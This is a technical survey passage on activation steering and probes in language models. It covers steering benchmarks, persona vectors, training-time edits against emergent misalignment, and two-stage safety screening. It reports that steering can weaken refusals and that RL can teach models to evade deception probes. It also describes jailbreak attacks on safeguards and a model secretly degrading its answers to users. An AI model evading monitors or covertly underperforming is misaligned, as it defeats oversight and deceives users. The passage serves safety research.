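### Steering against prompting on AxBench

The benchmark covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Each method had 144 training examples per concept. In half of them, GPT-4o mini had worked the concept into a reply. The other half were ordinary replies from the Gemma model.

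To test steering, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions for each concept. A steering method also needs a strength, so they tried 14, picked the best one on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

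A reply with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a single grade of 0 makes the whole score 0. To test detection, the team measured how well each method separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These are the averages over layers:

| Method | Steering, 2B model (0–2) | Steering, 9B model (0–2) | Detection, both models (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
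| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through a few added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection score | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's weight vector | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

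The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at least three-quarters of the replies steered with mean-difference vectors got a 0 for the concept, the instruction or fluency. Prompting scored 50% higher on the larger model, while the steering methods' scores hardly changed.

AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The poor results therefore apply to methods that add a single direction, but not to every method that edits activations. Training the direction helped ReFT-r1, but a vector trained only to make the example replies more likely averaged 0.03, the lowest score of all.

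The best detectors were often bad at steering. The linear probe tied for first in detection but ranked near the bottom in steering. Choosing an SAE feature by its detection score raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The detection scores also make most of the methods look better than they are, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. When the team added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1% of the texts contained the concept, every method did worse. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for ReFT-r1 and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE.

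SAEs may have done badly partly because of their labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words rather than broader ideas, so a feature could steer well towards something its label doesn't mention. The task is also artificial. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* that the task rewards a model for mentioning a concept even where it is irrelevant, which few developers would want.

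Later learned methods have come closer to prompting, but none clearly beat it in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. HyperSteer scored 0.93 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.07 for prompting in AxBench, but the two scores come from different sets of instructions, so the remaining gap is uncertain.

### The same recipes on 36 models

AxBench tested two models from one family, and many steering papers have tested only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods try to compress a prompt's worked examples into a vector, so that the model can do the task without them. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the model's activation at one layer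 after reading five examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer in a new prompt.

The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, forming past tenses, naming capitals and translating single words. For each model and task, the team compared the steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the steered model reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

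| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures use the best layer for every pairing, which favors steering. Even so, a developer who applied the default function-vector recipe to a new model and task would have had about a one-in-five chance of nearly matching a prompt with five examples.

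The best layer and the number of attention heads needed both varied widely between models and tasks. The variation in the number of heads undermines the idea that a handful of heads perform a task. For capitals in Mistral 7B, function vectors had no effect until they were built from 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

The team also tested DoLa, which changes the choice of token without editing activations. It compares the final token probabilities with the logit lens probabilities at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the first Llama 7B, which belongs to the only model family tested in the original DoLa paper. Across nine other models, DoLa improved one, left five unchanged and made three worse. The original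 paper had also skipped a normalisation step, which inflated another of its TruthfulQA scores from 0.52 to 0.64.

Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers, the type of attention, the vocabulary size or several other design choices could explain why a recipe fails on a particular model, but found no pattern. They didn't have the resources to train models that differed in only one respect, so the cause is still unknown.

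### Traits steer better than people

Function vectors target small, well-defined tasks. Bas and Novak tested steering on 50 broader behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, such as neuroticism and speaking as Marie Curie, and compared it with simply telling the model what to be in a prompt. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
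| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates and athletes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting was mixed. Steering produced double spacing reliably, but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector might make a model sound like a scientist without supplying facts about Curie's life. Their data only partly support this. When they varied the steering strength, the effect peaked highest for archetypes and formatting, and lower for personality traits and misaligned behaviour. Steering towards public figures worked poorly in both analyses, so that is the safest part of the finding. They steered at only one layer, and another might suit the weaker categories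 better.

Steering raised the tendency to make things up by over 60 points more than prompting did. Prompting may be a weak baseline, because a model trained to be accurate and harmless can be less likely to follow an instruction to misbehave.

Steering produced lower-quality replies than prompting, with average relevance to the question of 44.0 against about 80 and average coherence of 49.3 against about 88. These averages cover all trials, including any with a badly chosen steering strength, so careful tuning would probably recover some of the loss. Still, a high trait score alone is not enough to show that steering works well, because a model could get one by talking about nothing except the trait.

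### Predicting success before steering

An average can also hide failures within a single behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 examples for each, and tested them on 500 more. They measured how much each vector raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the alternative. The average effect was positive, but the effect was negative on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

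Researchers tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, and still work about equally well. Success depended much more on the behaviour than on how they wrote the prompts.

Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector $s$ and the difference $\delta_i$ for each pair of examples:

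$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot s}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|s\|}$$

Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, the steering vector, is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. The differences (2, 6) and (2, −6) give the same steering vector, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes neither pair well. Separability, the other predictor, is the distance between the positive and negative groups along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a longer follow-up, again found that both predict success.

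This helps explain why Bas and Novak found no link between the distance separating two groups of activations and the strength of the resulting vector. Distance does not measure how scattered the examples are. The studies also differ in their models and behaviours, so scatter may not be the whole explanation.

To help predict how well an SAE feature will steer a model, a developer could check how many other features point in similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found weak to moderate correlations between that number and how well a feature steers. How often features fired together was not a reliable predictor.

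*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test to predict where steering will work, without any training or steering. The test applies the logit lens at each layer to prompts with one-word answers and counts how often the top word is the right answer. This share is the layer's linear accessibility. Billa measured it for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, on five models. A concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. For example, continents had an accessibility of about 0.7 and were easy to steer, while most concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05 and could hardly be steered.

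The reason is that a vector added late in the model passes almost directly into the output matrix. If $C$ stands for normalisation followed by that matrix, then roughly

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so the vector $d$ helps only if $C(d)$ gives a high score to the desired word. An ordinary probe doesn't measure this. In Billa's tests a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. A more flexible decoder also found some concepts many layers before the logit lens did. Billa infers that adding a mean-difference vector fails in those layers because the concept is present in a form that the output matrix can't yet read.

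Choosing the layer by linear accessibility also worked well for four of five broader groups of questions on Gemma-2-2B, where steering at the chosen layer had at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For the fifth group, geography, steering at the chosen layer had almost no effect. Measuring linear accessibility takes roughly a thirtieth as much compute as trying every layer of a 32-layer model.

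The headline correlations are high partly because they include a cluster of concepts with zero accessibility, which almost always have zero steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but at least 0.84 on the others. Billa also designed the 24 concepts to share a format. Across ordinary question sets with different formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

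A high accessibility score can also be misleading when steering has little left to change. The gender concept scored 0.5, but steering it had little effect because the model already gave "she" a probability of about 40%. Every main test used single-word answers, so the score has not been shown to predict whether steering will make a model less sycophantic or more honest over a whole reply.

### Changes in behaviour nobody targeted

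A vector that works can still alter behaviour the developer never meant to touch. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to reduce false claims, to reduce bias or to comply with harmful requests, then tested it on 17 datasets covering such things as reasoning, sycophancy and moral judgement. They summarise the side effects as entanglement, the typical size of the change on the set $P$ of untargeted datasets:

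$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$. If three scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 4.9. The measure also counts unexpected improvements as side effects, which makes sense for a developer who wants to change only one thing.

Reasoning was stable, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and in moral and political judgement. In these areas entanglement exceeded 10% for Llama and was around 5% for the other two models. Testing only reasoning and general knowledge would have missed most of these unintended changes.

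The direction of side effects was hard to predict. Steering against claims that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing one form of bias could make another worse. The intended effects varied almost as much. Two methods improved Llama's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by about 50%, but the same kind of steering hardly worked on Gemma and Qwen.

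Siu and colleagues normally rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this check made steering at least as strong for two of the three targets, but often more than doubled the entanglement. A quick test on unrelated text can therefore remove many of the worst vectors before a full evaluation.

### One fixed setting and unfamiliar inputs

A researcher can tune the steering strength for each test, but a deployed product needs a single strength that works for all its users. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the strength once, on separate data, and keeps it fixed. To pass, a method must produce the behaviour consistently, preserve performance on general benchmarks, and keep working when the context or format of the input changes.

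For refusal, none of the eight reported combinations of four models and two methods passed all three checks. Mean-difference vectors preserved general ability on all four models but held up on altered inputs only on Gemma-7B. ITI, a method that takes its directions from probes, failed every check on every model.

These verdicts depend heavily on the thresholds Ding and colleagues set. ITI raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 74%, which many developers would call a success. It still failed the check for control because the check also requires a high absolute score and consistency between questions. The models were also fairly old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

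The test of altered inputs was also strict, because the worst result determined the outcome. The steered models kept 87% to 98% of their original score on average, but only 64% to 83% in the worst condition. That condition put the question into an unusual text encoding, and scores fell to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The models may have been unable to read the question, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering.

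Rewording a question without changing its meaning is a better test, because the model should still understand it. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested four steering methods this way on five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Their measure of whether steering still pushed answers the intended way fell by up to 64%. When the wording of the training examples changed, an automatic method for choosing the layer shifted its choice by up to 17 layers. Building vectors from the reworded text recovered some of the lost effect.

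Le and Le searched for the changes that did the most harm, so an ordinary paraphrase should do less harm than those changes did. The worst case still matters when a vector is used as a safeguard, because some users will look for wording that defeats it.

### Weaker safeguards

Steering can also weaken working safeguards. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to make four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. Most of the methods worked, including on a second set of requests that had not been used to build the vectors.

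Steering made every model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, even when the researchers had built the vectors to preserve proper refusals. The methods that removed the most needless refusals often weakened protection the most. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, and still refused most plainly harmful requests, so these checks did not reveal the problem.

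According to Goyal and Daumé, the problem arises because harmful requests written to look acceptable have activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore affects the disguised ones too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for other behaviours could weaken or strengthen a model's resistance to manipulation, depending on the behaviour, because they overlapped with the directions involved in refusal.

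### Where steering does well

Many of these side effects come from adding the same vector to every input. Siu and colleagues got better results with conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a detector flags the input. It controlled compliance with harmful requests as effectively as unrestricted steering on all three models, with much less entanglement. It was also generally the most effective setting for reducing false claims. It did badly on bias, probably because questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions used to set the detector's threshold, so the detector fired too often. In Llama, conditional steering against false claims still made the model more biased and less careful about harmful requests.

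Activation capping, described earlier, is selective in the same way, and it cut harmful responses without lowering scores on capability benchmarks.

The most encouraging results concern honesty. In 2026, researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts designed to make them dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to counteract the prompts. One method added the same vector to the activations at every token. The other two used a linear classifier to find activations on the wrong side of a threshold, and edited only those. All three methods restored much of the normal behaviour, but the two selective ones did less damage to general knowledge, conversation and instruction following.

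The same team tested a single honesty direction from the normal model in situations it was not built for. The direction significantly raised scores on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressured to lie. It also reduced deception between models playing the social game Among Us, and restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. On *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models trained to hide particular behaviours from investigators, it doubled the rate at which the hidden behaviours were discovered.

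A model told to be dishonest by its system prompt is only a stand-in for one that has learned to deceive, though the result on the misaligned model suggests that the method can do more than undo prompts. A discovery rate can also double and remain low. Still, these tests use larger and newer models than most of the negative studies, and they cover behaviour well outside the data used to build the vector. They also cover a situation where prompting is at a disadvantage, because an instruction to be honest competes with every other instruction in the conversation, while a steering vector acts on the activations that result from all of them.

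### What a fair test must contain

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general ability, two checked behaviour closely related to the target, and none checked whether steering preserved that related behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A fair test needs all of these checks. The choice of related behaviours should depend on the purpose of the steering. For example, a test of steering meant to reduce needless refusals has to include requests the model ought to refuse.

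Researchers should compare steering with a prompt developed as carefully as the vector, and with fine-tuning on the same examples. They should choose the layer and strength on separate data and then keep them fixed. They should also test random vectors of the same length as a control.

Evaluations of steering should grade whole replies for relevance and coherence as well as for the target behaviour, and report the share of inputs on which steering made things worse. If a test alters the inputs, it should also run the unsteered model on them. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the steering vector has stopped working or the model can't handle the altered text. Evaluations should also cover several model families, because a recipe that works on one model often fails on another.

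## Using internal representations in training and in live products

Developers have to apply a steering vector during every reply, so every reply is exposed to its side effects. They can instead use the same directions while fine-tuning a model, then release it to run without steering. In live products, they can use directions to read activations without changing them or the reply.

### Checking training data with persona vectors

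Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that aren't obvious from the training data. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice or insecure code, a model may also behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer who notices it only in the finished model's replies has already paid for the training run, so it would help to detect the risk in the data before training.

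Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are steering vectors for character traits such as being evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that can build one from only a plain-language description of the trait. The result is an ordinary mean-difference vector, taken at the layer where it steers most strongly.

*Concept Influence* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model the trait. One way to do this is to compare each training reply $y$ with the reply $y_0$ that the model would itself have written to the same prompt $x$:

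$$\Delta(x, y) = \big(\bar{h}(x, y) - \bar{h}(x, y_0)\big)\cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the activation averaged over the reply's tokens, and $\hat{v}$ is the persona vector scaled to length one. Suppose a training reply about investments projects onto the "evil" vector at 6, while the model's own reply projects at 2. The difference of 4 is a sign that training on this example could push the model toward the trait. If a training reply about a murder trial projects at 7 and the model's own reply does too, the high value comes from the subject, and the example is probably harmless. The average of $\Delta$ over a dataset roughly predicts how far training will move the model along the trait.

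This score measures how much an example resembles the trait, which may differ from what the model learns from it. Gradient-based influence methods estimate the learning directly. In their simplest form, one training step on an example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes any measured quantity $m$ by about

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\, \nabla m \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on that example and both gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. *Concept Influence* combines this approach with concept vectors, so that $m$ concerns a trait rather than the wording of one particular reply, and reports higher accuracy as a result. The extra accuracy has a price, since a gradient requires a backward pass for every example and a projection does not.

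### Supplying the trait during training

Persona vectors can also let a developer use training data that would otherwise teach a model an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the trait's vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it before release. Adding a vector for evil, for example, can keep the model from becoming evil. If the vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to produce that trait.

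Suppose a set of training replies fits best when the activation's component along the trait direction is 5, and the model starts at 1. In the simplest case, training closes whatever gap remains:

| Amount added during training | Change the model learns | Component after the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 5 |
| 2 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |

The right amount leaves the component unchanged in the released model, but too much makes the model learn to compensate and end up on the other side of its starting point. The amount needed varies from token to token in real data, so no single strength can cancel the pressure exactly.

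*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a working implementation of preventative steering, which adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token position and on every forward pass. A strength of 5 worked better than 1, the only other strength tried. The study compared preventative steering with several other methods on nine set-ups, measuring how much the model learned of both the unwanted trait and the wanted one. The second measure is needed because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would score perfectly on the first.

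Developers can get a similar effect through prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In a toy version, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment and weakened backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The proposed explanation, which matches the table above, is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general.

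Inoculation prompting requires no access to activations. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) mentions that Tan and colleagues did it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where a customer supplies only text. The study's own version placed one of three prompts, chosen at random for each training example, before the user's first message. An instruction can also affect different tokens differently, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token. The vector is more useful when a trait is hard to put into words, or when the model doesn't respond strongly to an instruction.

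Preventative steering, which pushes a model towards a harmful trait during training, could have side effects, such as making it easier to get harmful answers from the model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out a test for this at 13 steering strengths from 0 to 3. At each strength, it measures the trait, how often attacks on the fine-tuned model succeed, whether the model complies with unsafe prompts, and how well it does on a general knowledge benchmark. It also subtracts the same steering vector from the original model while that model writes its replies, but there it measures only the trait and coherence. The design can therefore show how preventative steering affects a model's safeguards, but not whether subtracting the vector at run time would do less harm.

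### Removing a concept during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach. The developer applies the removal edit described earlier to the unwanted directions during fine-tuning, so the model can't use them to fit the data.

For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), deleting that direction means the later layers receive (0, 4). If a weight change raised the first number from 3 to 10, they would still receive (0, 4), so the change would not improve the model's predictions and training would not favor it. The model has to fit the data in some other way, ideally the way the developer wanted. After training, the developer stops deleting the direction.

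*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a closely related edit on data that cause emergent misalignment. The researchers identified a subspace (a few directions and all their combinations) that seemed to carry a misaligned persona, and removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| No edit | 27.7% |
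| Persona subspace held out | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size held out | 27.5% |
| No edit, two passes through the data | 25.3% |
| Persona subspace held out, two passes through the data | 0.024% |

The random control is the most informative row. Deleting a random subspace changed almost nothing, which suggests that preventing misalignment depends on which directions are deleted, not just on disrupting training. Each of the first three rows is based on 2,100 responses. If the responses are independent, the true rate of misalignment could still be as high as about 0.14% when none of the 2,100 are misaligned. Earlier work had found that misalignment could rise again with more training, but here it hardly rose in the second pass.

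The persona subspace overlapped with the direction for the model's normal assistant character (cosine similarity 0.565), so the edit might have worked only because it interfered with the model's move away from that character. The researchers removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and misalignment stayed at 0.0%.

Both CAFT and preventative steering require the developer to know which direction to protect. Like other edits to a direction, they could fail if the model has a second copy of the information, but the 0.024% result is good evidence that this did not happen much with one kind of data and one kind of misbehaviour.

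### When a probe becomes part of the reward

A probe can do more than warn a developer about a model. In reinforcement learning, its output can be part of the reward for each reply:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, p(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the reply is deceptive, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Using a probe is attractive because it takes far less computation than having a second language model read the reply. The probe may also use information that the reply doesn't show, such as whether the model represents its own statement as false.

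The main objection is that training rewards a low probe score, and honesty is only one way to get one. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and deception earns a slightly higher task reward:

| Reply | Task reward | Probe's estimate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Deceptive, with activations that the probe doesn't recognise | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

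Training first favours honesty over ordinary deception, as intended. But if the model ever produces the third kind of reply, training will favour that even more. The probe then no longer detects the deception, so the developer has lost a monitor and still hasn't fixed the behaviour. The change needed to evade the probe can be small, as Jiang's example of a fact stored twice shows. If a probe reads only the first copy, the model can erase that copy and keep using the second.

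How easily a model learns to evade a probe should depend on how the probe is used in training. If the developer treats the probe as part of the network and computes gradients through it, each update changes the weights in the direction that lowers the probe's score. The smallest change that does so may be a slight shift in the activations at the layer the probe reads. If the probe only grades replies, training can reinforce evasion only after a reply has evaded the probe by chance, which makes evasion harder to find but still possible.

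Reinforcement learning is enough to produce evasion in some cases. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that a new probe quickly recovered performance, which levelled off once 5% of its training data came from the altered model. The information had therefore moved to where the old probe couldn't detect it but a new linear classifier could. Developers can practically defend against this by refitting the probe as the model changes, but someone has to label examples of the new behaviour. This is easy for harmful requests, since anyone can read the request, but developers may not know which replies are deceptive, which is why they would use a deception probe in the first place.

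A low probe score after training can also mean that the model changed its wording rather than its internal representation. A researcher can check which happened by running the original model on the altered model's replies. If the probe still misses them, the new wording alone is enough to evade it. If the probe detects them in the original model but not in the altered one, the altered model represents the same text differently.

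It would also help to fit a second probe, at another layer or on other data, and keep it out of the model's training. If the penalised probe's score falls while the second probe's score stays high, the behaviour has probably survived. This test can fail when both probes depend on the same direction, so it can't replace direct tests of behaviour.

Preventative steering and CAFT create less of this pressure, because neither rewards the model for a low reading. RECAP, Dingeto's method from the section on verbalizers, reverses the pressure by rewarding the model for keeping chosen content readable.

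### Why a probe is cheap enough for every request

In a live product, a linear probe reads activations that the model already computes. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, the probe adds 8,192 multiplications per token. A 70-billion-parameter model performs roughly 70 billion per token, so the probe increases computation by about one part in 8.5 million. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier reading the same text would increase it by about 11%.

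The larger classifier is usually more accurate on difficult cases, so a developer can screen every request with the probe and run the classifier only on those the probe flags. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the probe catches 98% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The classifier then flags as harmful 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

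| | All requests | Flagged by the probe | Blocked after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 19,998 | 200 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.01% | 0.5% | 32% |

These numbers are invented, but they show what each stage is for. The probe alone would block about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one, which is too many for any product. Using the probe as a filter means the classifier runs on only 2% of the traffic, which cuts its added cost from 11% to about 0.2%. The probe's threshold should be low, because any harmful request it misses never reaches the classifier. In practice, the classifier will probably do worse than it would on ordinary requests, because the harmless requests that reach it already look suspicious.

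### Two-stage screening in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic uses this arrangement in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, but has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity work and passes anything suspicious to a trained language-model classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the conversation. If they block it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces.

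Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible. On ExploitBench, where a model must build working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

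The safeguards were hard to defeat. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a task into small pieces and rewind the conversation whenever the system blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Competitors couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a blocked conversation, so a determined attacker would have had more options.

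The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Its testers found a jailbreak for single questions about offensive cybersecurity within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete one. All these tests targeted the whole system, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the probe.

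The safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding and command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner.

A new probe also has to be trained for each model, because models don't share an activation space. A text classifier can move between models much more easily. The public competition used the same classifier as Fable 5 but needed a new probe, trained on Opus 4.8's activations with the same data.

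Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two stages. By then the probe was sending anything related to cybersecurity to the classifier, which left more of the judgement to the classifier. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5. Anthropic also used linear probes to help assemble test data, by finding real conversations about software flaws that a language model then graded.

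### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic's first version of Fable 5 had another safeguard, meant to avoid speeding up rival developers of frontier models. It covered requests for help with tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted before Anthropic revised it, users would not see the safeguard operate. Fable 5 would stay in use but become less effective, through methods such as changes to the prompt, steering vectors, or fine-tuning of a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

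Anthropic had therefore disclosed that the limits existed, but not when they applied. The wording also leaves open whether the launched version used steering vectors, because it presents them as one example of a method. The revised card confirms only that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it ran.

Researchers objected within hours. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is itself misaligned, and that Anthropic could have used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it did for cybersecurity. Others thought the policy protected Anthropic's commercial lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised the day after the release and promised to make the safeguard visible.

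Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison reproduced. People can repeatedly test a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company launch sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic now considered this the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would instead go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

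Secrecy has some engineering merit, but it makes errors hard to find. Users can't distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so nobody reports the false positives. The weakening is also difficult to control. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of apparent distress, although the launched version did not increase those signs. Falling back to a weaker but intact model avoids both problems, because users can see that the switch has happened and the weaker model's behaviour is already known from its own tests.

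### Reading and steering a model split across processors

Most experiments in earlier sections used models that fit on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). Llama 3.1 70B takes about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it has to be split across several. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a part of every weight matrix. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs add these together to get the block's update to the residual stream.

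Steering code must account for that sum. Suppose four processors hold the partial results 1, 2, 0.5 and −0.5 for one entry of the vector, which add up to 3. Adding a steering value of 1 after the sum gives 4, as intended. If each processor adds it before the sum, the result is 7. The program raises no error, but it steers at four times the chosen strength.

Reading has its own difficulty, because software for running large models discards activations as soon as it no longer needs them. It keeps only a cache of the attention blocks' intermediate results, so that each new token takes a single pass through the model. Some logit-lens tools ignore this cache and run the model again for each layer. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, avoid the repeated passes in three steps:

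1. They put a wrapper around each layer they want to study, which exposes the outputs of its attention block, its MLP and the whole layer.
2. While the model writes its reply, the wrapper saves these vectors for the newest token only.
3. When the reply is finished, they pass all the saved vectors through the output matrix together and keep the few highest-scoring tokens at each position.

The memory needed is the product of the number of tokens, the vector length, the number of layers and the bytes per number. For 1,500 tokens in Llama 3.1 70B, that is 1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes, or about 1.97 GB for each of the three kinds of output. Saving a score for every token in the vocabulary of about 128,000 would take nearly 16 times as much memory. Desai and colleagues report an actual saving of up to 7 times but give no table of memory measurements.

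They measured speed on four GPUs with 48 GB each, using Llama 3.1 8B so that the older method could run:

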